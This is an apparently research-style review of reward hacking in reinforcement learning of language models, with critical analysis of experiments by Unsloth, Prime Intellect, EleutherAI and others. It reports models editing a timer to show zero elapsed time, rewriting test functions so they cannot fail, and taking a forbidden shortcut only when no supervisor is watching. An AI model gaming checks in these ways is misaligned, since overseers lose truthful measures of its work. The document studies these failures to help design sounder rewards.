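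Once all eight rollouts for a prompt had the same length, their advantages were zero and the reward stopped improving. The optimizer could then only reduce the small KL penalty, which it did quickly. The write-up's suggested fixes are a larger model, a better system prompt, a lower limit on answer length, a stronger KL penalty, or a judge that penalizes incoherent text, but only the judge would correct the reward. The faulty reward only partly explains the result, because a 20-character answer would have earned far more than a string of digits, and the model did not find it.

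Unsloth's *RL Reward Hacking*, a guide from the maker of a popular training library, describes a run in which the 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss learns to write fast code for multiplying matrices. The reward depends on the code's measured running time, which the model found ways to reduce without writing a better algorithm. It called existing optimized libraries, and it stored the result of a calculation to return instantly the next time. It also looked for the finished answer among Python's global variables, and it edited the timing function to report zero elapsed time.

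Calling a library or storing a result makes the code return faster, so the timer was accurate and the experimenter had failed to specify what kind of speed they wanted. Editing the timer, which researchers call reward tampering, makes the measurement false. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking, since a complete reward function would also penalize interference with the timer.

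### A hidden score beside the reward

Most runs lack a second measure accurate enough to show exactly how far the reward has diverged from the task. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017, were designed to provide one. Each game has an observed reward, which the player receives, and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on only the observed reward. They used GRPO with groups of four rollouts.

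They trained on four games. In two of them, the observed reward differs from the hidden score:

- In Boat Race, the player should complete laps of a circuit. It earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction.
- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut runs through a forbidden tile. The hidden score penalizes the shortcut always, but the observed reward penalizes it only when a supervisor is present.

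In the other two, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift, the reward and the hidden score are identical.

Before training, all four models scored close to the minimum on every game, with no gap of this kind between the two measures. Afterwards the gap was plain. (The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two games ended before they had fully converged.)

| Game and model size | Observed reward | Hidden score | Approximate maximum hidden score |
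|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 | 45 to 50 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | 40 | 25 | 40 |

In Boat Race, the models repeatedly stepped on and off an arrow tile to collect its reward instead of going round the track. In Absent Supervisor, they took the shortcut whenever they weren't punished for it. The larger model did better on both measures, but the gap between the two measures stayed at about 15 points.

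Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies that did not change the reward. They replaced GRPO with a variant that assigns credit to individual steps, and they let the model see ten past moves instead of two. Telling the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. A small bonus for more random token choices had no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

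They conclude that the underlying problem is exploration, because the models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once and settle on it before trying the intended behaviour. This fits their observation that the models never sampled a full lap. But judging by their own figures, more exploration might not have been enough. An untrained model of 235 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did complete laps. Its hidden score of 48.4 was about as high as possible, yet it earned an observed reward of only 24.1. The trained models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth. If the episodes were equally long, completing laps earned barely more than stepping back and forth, so training would have done little to reinforce laps even if a model had discovered them.

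The faulty reward explains the hacking even better in Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more than the safe path, so a model that knew both paths would still learn to take the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model came close to the maximum observed reward of about 40, and better training on that reward could not have led it to take the safe path.

Errors in the reward alone do not easily explain the results in Island Navigation. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, even though the reward there is exactly the designer's measure of success and reaching the goal would have earned the most. Each step loses a point and the water ends the episode, so drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs at that size did not do so reliably. In Distributional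 Shift, where the reward is also correct, training worked well for all four model sizes.

### Revising the reward by trial and error

An experimenter that finds one of these errors will usually change the reward and train again, as most human designers do. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the researchers behind eight published driving systems explained how they designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by hand until the system drove satisfactorily.

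Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), studied what this process does to the reward. They suspected that people overfit rewards in the way that a model can overfit its training data. They call the combination of algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. Let $M$ be the true measure of success, and let $\mathbb{E}[M \mid r, D]$ be its average value after training on reward $r$ in contexts drawn from $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to the contexts $D_1$ in which its designer tried it if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

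$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid r_1, D_1] > \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_2, D_1] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_1, D] < \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_2, D]$$

where $D$ is the wider range of contexts.

Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The player should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained players on 5,196 such functions, ranked the functions by how well the players did, and repeated this with different settings. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, where 0 means the orders are unrelated. Changing the learning rate gave a τ of only 0.11, and changing how heavily the player discounts future reward gave values between 0.04 and 0.12.

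Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards written by people, five of the six comparisons between algorithms gave values between −0.08 and 0.13. In the most extreme case, the same reward led to 232,055 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues had picked this case for its large difference, so they repeated it 30 times. The difference shrank but remained large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

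They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train the best player they could. The participants tried about four rewards each. Of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly generous because it required only one algorithm and an average difference of four steps per episode.

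In 16 of the 30 submissions, the behaviour that earned the most reward was not the best behaviour for the task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed only when the two were far apart. One participant chose −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best strategy under this reward is to stay at the water and collect 0.3 at every step, so the player drinks until the episode ends and never eats, even though the values seem to rank the states sensibly. Most participants judged each state on its own in this way and forgot that the algorithm adds the rewards up.

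Almost all the participants added rewards for subgoals, although every available algorithm could have learned from the simple true measure. An AI experimenter is probably at least as likely to do the same, because it can add another term to the reward function in a few seconds.

Suppose such an experimenter tries 20 rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a single learning rate and keeps the best reward. Whether that reward would work elsewhere hardly matters if the user only wants the trained model, but it matters a great deal if the user wants to reuse the reward on a larger model or compare training methods. If the experimenter tunes the reward with some feature of the algorithm switched on and then switches the feature off, performance may fall only because the reward no longer fits, and the experimenter would wrongly report that the feature had improved performance.

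Booth and colleagues worked with small game-playing programs, and nobody has shown that the rankings would be as unstable for language models trained with GRPO. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward design methods for simulated robots, provides similar evidence. It rebuilt 14 published methods, most of them relatives of Eureka, in one program and tested 30 design choices across nine tasks, such as how much feedback the language model sees between rounds. Only four choices clearly helped, though many of the others had seemed useful where their inventors first tried them. Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms instead of rethinking the reward.

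### Tightening the reward, and where that stops

If the reward is at fault, the obvious remedy is to correct it. Unsloth did this for the matrix code, one exploit at a time:

| What the model did | What Unsloth changed |
|---|---|
| called optimized libraries | inspect the code for imports from outside the standard library |
| stored and reused results | overwrite the cache with a large dummy matrix, and time repeated runs |
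| read the answer from global variables, edited the timer | run the code without access to global variables |

According to Unsloth, the model then wrote genuinely faster code, though the guide gives no measurements. In the testbed, adding the answer to the tags-only reward was enough to make both scores rise, which is a more modest success. An agent is well placed to make such repairs because it can read hundreds of rollouts, notice that they have all turned into digits, and change the reward within minutes. It can also try some obvious exploits on the reward before training starts, which is one of the checks described later.

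Fixing a reward function can cause new problems. The strict extractor, for example, rejected correct answers that lacked tags. When a group contains both a rejected correct answer and an accepted one, GRPO trains the model to make the rejected answer less likely, even if its reasoning was equally good.

The more basic difficulty is that the experimenter has to foresee every loophole or wait until the model finds it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers make sure a reward works in the situations they have in mind, but the same reward may lead to unwanted behaviour in a new one. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer intended, given the situations they had considered, and acting cautiously where the intention is unclear. GRPO does neither and trains the model directly on the written reward.

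A reward can be unsound even if experts wrote it and it has been in use for a long time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined robots trained on machine-written rewards for the walking and crawling tasks of a public benchmark for humanoid robots. Of 67 trained controllers, 9 earned more than 75% of the maximum under the benchmark's own expert-written reward. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings of the robots and judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The study is small, the raters were not independent, and whether a gait looks natural is partly a matter of taste. But the researchers also wrote simple scripts that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot, neither of which is walking or crawling. In another benchmark, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3,000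 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

In such cases, tightening the training reward would not have helped as long as the experimenter used the benchmark's reward to decide when the job was done. More generally, Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that an unhackable reward is almost never available, so they recommend preventing hacking by restricting which policies the model can reach or by limiting how strongly training optimizes the reward.

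## The view that reward hacking comes from training dynamics

Two models trained with the same flawed reward function can differ in whether they exploit it. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, argues in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026) that this is because reward hacking is a "dynamics problem". A model turns to a flaw, it says, when the intended task no longer gives it anything to learn, either because it has mastered the task or because it has no chance of succeeding. The post first presents this explanation as a complement to the view that blames the reward function, but its conclusion goes further and describes hacking as a problem of training gradients instead of reward specification.

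### A planted word

Prime Intellect tested the idea by putting a flaw into the reward on purpose. In most of its runs, the prompt asked for a short text that followed a list of rules. One prompt, about the benefits of exercise, had nine, including exactly five sentences, no commas and the word "energy" at least twice. A program checked the rules and computed a visible score, normally the share of rules the text obeyed. The reward function also contained a hidden score of 1 if the text included the word "silver" and 0 if it did not. With $w$ as the hidden weight, the reward was

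$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}}$$

Silver has nothing to do with exercise and the prompt never mentioned it, so counting the word "silver" gives an exact measure of hacking. Each run trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. A run took about 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

From these runs, Prime Intellect derives three conditions for a hack to take over:

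- The hidden score must vary between rollouts, or it produces no advantage.
- The untrained model must already produce the hack now and then, however rarely.
- The visible score must not dominate the update.

The first two conditions follow from how group-based training works. The third is the distinctive claim. Prime Intellect explains it as a budget in which each rollout provides only about one bit of information, whether it was better or worse than its group's average, and the components of the reward compete for that bit.

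The advantage formula shows how such competition could arise. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight contains the word and $w$ is 0.1 (Prime Intellect does not report its value). If all eight visible scores are equal, the rollout with the word gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as any lone success, whatever the weight. If instead half the visible scores are 0.6 and half are 0.8, its advantage is −0.03 when it belongs to the weaker half and +1.66 when it belongs to the stronger half. The average is about +0.81, less than a third of its advantage when the visible scores are equal.

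In this example, the hack's advantage therefore shrinks but does not disappear when the model still has something to learn from the task. It shrinks only because of the division by the standard deviation. Without that division, the word's average advantage is 0.0875 in both cases, and the visible scores only add noise. The competition that Prime Intellect describes may therefore depend on dividing by the standard deviation.

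*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports the same bias more generally, finding that GRPO's advantage favours the high-variance components of a reward. It corrects this by rescaling the components to count equally. That should help when the flawed component varies a lot, but it would probably backfire on a planted word, whose score hardly varies at first. The difficulty of each component matters too. *COPO* (2025) describes runs with one reward for format and one for correctness, in which the model learns the format first and neglects its reasoning. The groups then become uniform and learning stops.

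### How fast the word took over

In one set of runs, Prime Intellect removed the rules, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
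| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that a rare hack only takes longer to learn and that no level of rarity is safe. The table supports this for the words it covers, but none of them was extremely rare. The percentages match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 in 640 stories. If that was the sample, the counts for the three rarest words are only one story apart, and their order could be chance. Assuming the batch of 128 counts individual rollouts, a run produces 12,800 stories, and about 20 of them would mention Tuesday even if the model learned nothing. A hack that the model produces once in a million rollouts would probably never appear in such a run, so training could not reinforce it.

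Rewarding a word also changed the rest of the story. When the word was "Tuesday", nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked shifted by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model apparently moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect, since a copper key or a copper-coloured leaf fits easily into a forest.

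In the experiment that bears most directly on the theory, Prime Intellect again used the word "silver" and the prompts with rules. It kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed how the visible score was calculated.

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|---|
| every rule must hold | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
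| any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| average over all rules | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| average over seven rules | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The order fits the theory, since the word took over fastest when the model could earn nothing from the task and slowest when the visible score could still improve. In these runs, a learnable task delayed hacking by a factor of about two but did not prevent it, because the word took over in all five.

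Some of the differences may also be noise, because Prime Intellect reports no repeated runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much such numbers vary. It reports 325 runs training Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a loophole, including ten runs of each of eight training recipes for the larger model. Predicting the median takeover step of five repeats from the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. A single run must be less reliable than a median of five. If Prime Intellect's runs vary as much, the differences between 47, 51 and 58 steps are weak evidence of a real effect, though the gap between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to noise.

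Another weakness of the comparison is that when Prime Intellect changed how the visible score worked, it also changed the penalty for the hack. Adding "silver" to a text may break a rule about sentence length. Under averaging, that lowers the visible score a little. When every rule must hold, it usually makes no difference, because the model almost always breaks another rule anyway. Someone who blames the reward function can therefore read the table as a comparison of five different incentives.

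The same goes for the most surprising result. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word may contain the letter v, which ruled out "silver", yet the model became more likely to use the word. The company's explanation is that the rule limited the visible score, since many ordinary words contain a v, so only the hidden score was left to improve. But the rule was also a weak deterrent. If the program averaged ten rules, breaking one lowered the reward by $(1-w)/10$ while the word added $w$, so using it raised the total reward whenever $w$ was above one eleventh. In a text that already contained another word with a v, adding "silver" did not lower the score under this rule any further.

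Prompts had mixed effects. The table gives the step at which the hack took over under each system prompt.

| System prompt | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 66 |
| do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| you may optimize for any scoring patterns | 51 | not within 100 steps |

Prime Intellect suggests that naming metals made related words such as "silver" more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. The ban sped up the hack at both model sizes, which gives this explanation some support. However, the permission prompt sped it up in one model and delayed it in the other, as would be expected if much of the variation is chance. If the run without a system prompt used the same set-up as the run averaging all rules, where the takeover took 58 steps, then the six-step difference between them was due to chance alone.

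Finally, Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden score within groups peaked no more than two steps from the takeover. This follows mostly from how the company defines the takeover, which is the point where half the texts contain the word. A score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. The peak may be a useful warning sign, but it adds no independent support for the theory.

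### When models leave the flaw alone

A planted word is an unusually easy hack. It takes one token, fits into almost any text and doesn't stop the model from also doing the task. A model that cheats on a programming problem usually has to find a sequence of steps that works, and it cheats instead of solving the problem.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to produce this kind of hacking. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. The easiest to exploit accepted any program with a particular string in a comment. The problem descriptions even contained disguised hints about the exploits. A second, secure verifier scored the same programs, so a gap between the two rewards indicated hacking.

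EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem. The models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the run it presents, the gap between the rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of the gap came from honest programs with bugs rather than from hacking, because some of the exploitable verifiers had too few tests to catch the bugs.

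The dynamics view would predict this if the models were still getting better at honest programming, but one would also expect it if they hardly ever tried an exploit. EleutherAI leans towards the second kind of explanation. It fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The dynamics view allows for Qwen's low rate, since it requires only that the model produce a hack now and then. But this makes the view difficult to refute, because whenever a hack fails to appear, one can say that it needs more time.

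*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) varied the starting model and kept the flawed reward fixed. The task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the problem and one with the test, and it can rewrite both. The reward depends on whether the test passes, plus a small reward for format, while a separate calculation checks whether the model solved the original problem. Of eight models trained directly on this reward, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The others got better at the arithmetic.

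Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its final answers. When they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, its hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to hack even after fine-tuning on the cheating examples. The reward alone cannot explain these differences, since it was the same in every case.

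It is less clear whether the results support the claim about learnable signal. In some models, hacking began when success at the arithmetic levelled off, as the theory predicts. In others, hacking displaced correct solutions that the model was already producing, which a lack of signal explains poorly. A simpler explanation is that rewriting the test earned the same reward as a correct solution and was easier to do reliably.

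Warnings also worked better here than in Prime Intellect's runs. Two prompts telling Qwen2.5-7B not to modify the tests kept hacking below 20%, but under the stricter one, the model stopped solving any problems. One difference is that these prompts prohibited the hack, while Prime Intellect's prompt banned a topic close to the rewarded word.

### Making honest reward scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, came closer to testing the theory directly. They trained two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so. In five runs of each model with different random seeds, training went through the same phases:

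1. In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but gained little, because the model wrote new tests that its own solution failed.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. The models then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail. This soon dominated training.

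After 200 training steps, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on 99.9% of new problems when it could. It solved 1.2% of new problems when it could not rewrite the tests, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without access to them.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. They tried a mix of easy and medium problems, and Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly. Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct rollouts could influence each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10 of the 256 rollouts in a step. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models.

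The limit is better evidence than Prime Intellect's comparison because it changes only how much the model learns from honest success. The problems, the loophole and the reward for a single rollout stay the same. Still, with a limit of ten, the model learns nothing from the eleventh correct solution in a step, while every successful hack counts. In effect, training rewards hacking more than honest work, and someone who blames the reward could fairly call this a second flaw in it.

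Deng and colleagues avoid this objection because they kept the reward the same and changed only the training recipe. They defined the takeover as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack. More rollouts per prompt could make the takeover happen earlier, presumably because the model then has more chances to find the hack. Starting with the easiest problems also led to an earlier takeover than many other orders. They suggest this order leaves the hard problems for the end, when few correct solutions remain to compete with the hack.

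They also built a simulator that learns from a few runs of a small model and predicts the takeover in a larger one. Four orderings that they designed by hand and picked with its help postponed the takeover by an average of 96.6% relative to four ordinary orderings, and the models produced slightly more correct programs before it happened. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $7 \times 10^{-5}$, the hack apparently never took over before the runs ended, since all prediction errors for that recipe are exactly zero. (A lower learning rate presumably slows honest learning as well.)

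These results confirm that the same reward can lead to very different amounts of hacking within a fixed number of steps. They also complicate Prime Intellect's link between the frequency of hacking and the speed of the takeover, because Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the takeover than one that hacked less.

The same part of a reward can help at one stage of training and do harm at another. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a reward for its intermediate steps as well as for the final result. Timing was clearly part of the problem, since after update 30 the reward for intermediate steps kept rising while the reward for results fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped without committing to an answer. The remedy was still a change to the reward.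 Gradually reducing the weight of the intermediate reward brought the agent's average score on three kinds of task to 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 it reached when trained on results alone.

### Where the two views part

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put both explanations into one calculation. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that it accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward improves but correct answers fall from 45% to 42%. With a dot for the rate of change, reward rises and correctness falls whenever $p$ is rising and

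$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

Whether $q$ grows depends on the model's current weights. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. The wrong share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, because hacks the model already produces earn reward, which reinforces them. The first term can have either sign. It is negative when the changes that turn rejected answers into correct ones also favour correct answers over hacks. If it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks even though the verifier still accepts wrong answers, so Prime Intellect is right that a flawed reward doesn't have to increase hacking at every point in training. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers, $q$ stays at zero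 whatever the dynamics. The calculation assumes smooth training on exact averages, so it shows what is possible but can't be used to predict when a particular GRPO run will start to hack.

Both sides can accept that a hack needs an error in the reward (the proxy must be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues) and that the model has to come across the hack before training can reinforce it. They disagree about whether a learnable task prevents the hack or only postpones it. In Prime Intellect's set-up, a text that follows every rule and contains "silver" earns more than any text without the word. With enough training, one would expect the model to find such texts for any hidden weight above zero. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) supports this. In its experiments with deliberately flawed rewards, standard GRPO led to a high rate of hacking by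 default, and penalizing only the hacks that a detector could spot left the model using the hacks that the detector missed.

In a small run, delaying a reward hack can be enough to avoid it. An experimenter that stops after 100 steps may never see a hack that would have become dominant at step 150, and choosing problems of moderate difficulty makes it more likely that the run will end before the hack does so. But the flaw remains in the environment, so the hack could still appear if someone later trains for longer or with more rollouts per prompt.

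A better experiment would vary how much the model can learn from the task while keeping the reward function and the effort the hack takes the same. The experimenter could train the model separately on three sets of problems: those the untrained model nearly always solves, those it solves about half the time and those it never solves. The untrained model should use the hack equally often on all three sets. Each set would need about ten runs with different seeds, and the runs should continue until the reward stops rising.

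If a learnable task only delays hacking, all three sets will end with similar amounts of it. If the task can suppress hacking, the middle set should show little of it for as long as the held-out metric keeps improving. The most informative test would be to add new problems that the model can partly solve after the hack has taken over. Competition between the two rewards could explain a fall in hacking at that point, but delay alone could not. At Prime Intellect's price of $0.64 per 100 steps, thirty runs of 500 steps would cost about $96.

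## The case for rewarding only complete success

An outcome-only reward gives credit only for complete success, which leaves one target for reward hacking. If the reward also gives credit for a valid format, a sensible tool call or passing three tests out of ten, each of these becomes another target, and the model can reach all of them without finishing the task. This can go wrong even when the scoring code is correct. In the testbed run that rewarded only tags, the model did write the tags, but its accuracy collapsed.

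Parts of a task are usually easier than the whole, so the model tends to find partial rewards first. GRPO adds to the problem because it scales rewards by their spread within each group of answers. If every answer in a group is wrong and only some are tidily formatted, a 0.1 formatting reward meant as a nudge counts as much as a full success would.

### Two precedents from early 2025

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained a large model, R1-Zero, to reason using GRPO and rewards computed by fixed rules. A program checked final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and ran submitted code on test cases. For these tasks, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models, which are trained to score answers or reasoning steps. It had seen models hack them in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics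 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

R1-Zero is a limited precedent for outcome-only rewards. DeepSeek added a format reward for putting the reasoning inside tags and weighted it equally with the accuracy reward, so a wrong answer in the right tags still earned some reward. DeepSeek had rejected learned judges but had not rejected partial credit. The run also drew 512 rollouts per step for 10,400 steps, more than five million in total, so rare successes had far more chances to appear than they would in a small run.

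Even the format reward may have been unnecessary. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, cites work in which models rewarded only for accuracy quickly learned the format from a well-designed prompt. The survey adds that format rewards may encourage hacking.

DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model, is a cleaner example. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on 24,000 programming problems, using 32 H100 graphics cards for two and a half weeks. For each problem, the reward function picked the 15 hardest tests, judged by input length. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a program earned the reward if it passed all 15 within a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds, and nothing otherwise. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that this rule keeps the model from learning tricks such as printing memorized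 answers to public tests, or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. Both tricks would earn some reward if the model got credit for each test passed.

DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated programming test, compared with 53% for the model it started from. This shows that an outcome-only reward can work, but not that partial credit would have done worse.

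### What current recipes do

Practice has since varied. *RefineRL* (2026) calls pass-or-fail the standard reward in reinforcement learning for code, and Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* uses it strictly. A program earns 1 if it passes every test for the problem and −1 if it gives a wrong answer. Each problem has hundreds of tests on average.

But *RefineRL* itself sets the reward to the square of the share of tests passed before the first failure, so a program that first fails on the eighth of ten tests gets 0.49. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the share of tests passed, plus a bonus of 2 for passing them all. With five tests, a program that passes four gets 0.8, and one that passes all five gets 3. Both reward functions give partial credit but make the last test worth much more than the first.

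Other recipes make partial credit depend on a strict condition. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a coding agent's reward is the share of requested changes it gets right, but only if everything that worked before still works. An agent that meets all 12 new requirements but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns nothing. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends rewarding the reasoning process, or similarity to a reference solution, only as an addition that stays in line with the final tests. One method it describes rewards good reasoning only when the code also runs correctly.

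*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning. By the end of training, the model did slightly better than one rewarded only for passing every test when each had a single attempt per problem. It did worse when each had many attempts and needed only one success. In one pair of runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, the two rewards led to different results on only 97 training problems, so partial credit did not enable the model to solve a new class of problems.

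*Beyond Binary* (2026) found that using the plain share of tests passed as the only reward did worse than an outcome-only reward, especially on harder benchmarks. Weighting the tests by difficulty did not fix this, but a version that also corrects for how the tests' difficulties cluster did better than both the plain share and the outcome-only reward. An experimenter who uses the plain share therefore gets a faster start at best and may end with a weaker model.

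### Small runs that paid for parts of the task

*VTool-R1* (2025) describes two reward designs that failed when training models to use image tools. Rewarding successful tool calls led the models to make calls that looked right but contributed nothing to the reasoning. Penalizing incorrect calls led them to stop using the tools. The final version rewarded only the correct answer.

*Teaching an LLM to Explore* (Alshehri, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a small run. Alshehri trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, the model saw the titles of about ten articles, chose which to open and submitted an answer within ten steps. The basic reward was token F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the words of the answer match those of the correct one. Alshehri ran GRPO three times with different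 rewards, for about 100 batches each.

| Reward | Mean training reward | F1 on 200 held-out questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, plus 0.2 for each relevant article opened (at most 0.4) | 0.108 | 0.123 | 1.0% |
| F1 only, and 0 if the model opened no article | 0.067 | 0.154 | 6.5% |
| the same, and 0 for answers that describe the search | 0.056 | 0.172 | 8.5% |

The run with the lowest training reward produced the best model. Its reward was lowest partly because a bonus raises the average reward and a penalty lowers it, whatever the model learns. Training reward is therefore a poor way to compare runs with different reward functions.

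The first run does seem to have made the model worse. It got 12 or 13 of the 200 questions exactly right after learning the format from 450 worked examples, but only two after training with the bonus. Alshehri concludes that the model learned to earn the bonus at the expense of answering correctly. However, the trained model opened fewer articles on average than the starting model (1.4 against 1.6), though it may have chosen them better.

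A more likely mechanism is the model's tendency to describe its search instead of giving an answer, which Alshehri discovered by reading the outputs. After the first run, about 120 of the 200 outputs did this, for example by stating which articles the model had opened. Such a reply earned almost nothing without the bonus, but with it the reply still earned 0.2 for each relevant article.

The last improvement is less convincing. The rise from 6.5% to 8.5% amounts to four questions, and Alshehri reports two different F1 scores for the starting model, 0.152 and 0.142, which gives an idea of how noisy the measurements are. For the third run, Alshehri also rewrote the prompt to forbid descriptions of the search. The new prompt may well have contributed more than the new penalty, because most of the penalized answers were already earning zero.

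All three rewards also gave partial credit for overlapping words, so the comparison tests the effect of one reward's extra bonus rather than of partial credit itself. None of the trained models performed well. For comparison, a simple program that opened the article whose title best matched the question and answered with that title reached an F1 of 0.246.

*Teaching a 0.5B Model to Be an Executive Assistant* describes a more complete collapse. The model read emails and a calendar, then wrote a reply and proposed or booked a meeting. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for the email, scheduling and conflict handling, minus penalties for faults such as generic phrasing. It peaked at 0.397 within the first seven steps, then fell to 0.14 and stayed there for the remaining 38. The model had settled on a single reply that earned 0.2 on almost any input. Its score on easy tasks fell from 0.493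 to 0.200.

The model probably kept giving the reply because its groups had become uniform, so training could no longer move it away. It is less likely that the model was exploiting partial credit, since the reply earned 0.2, less than the model had been earning before. An outcome-only reward would have given the reply zero, but a model that kept repeating it would have been just as stuck.

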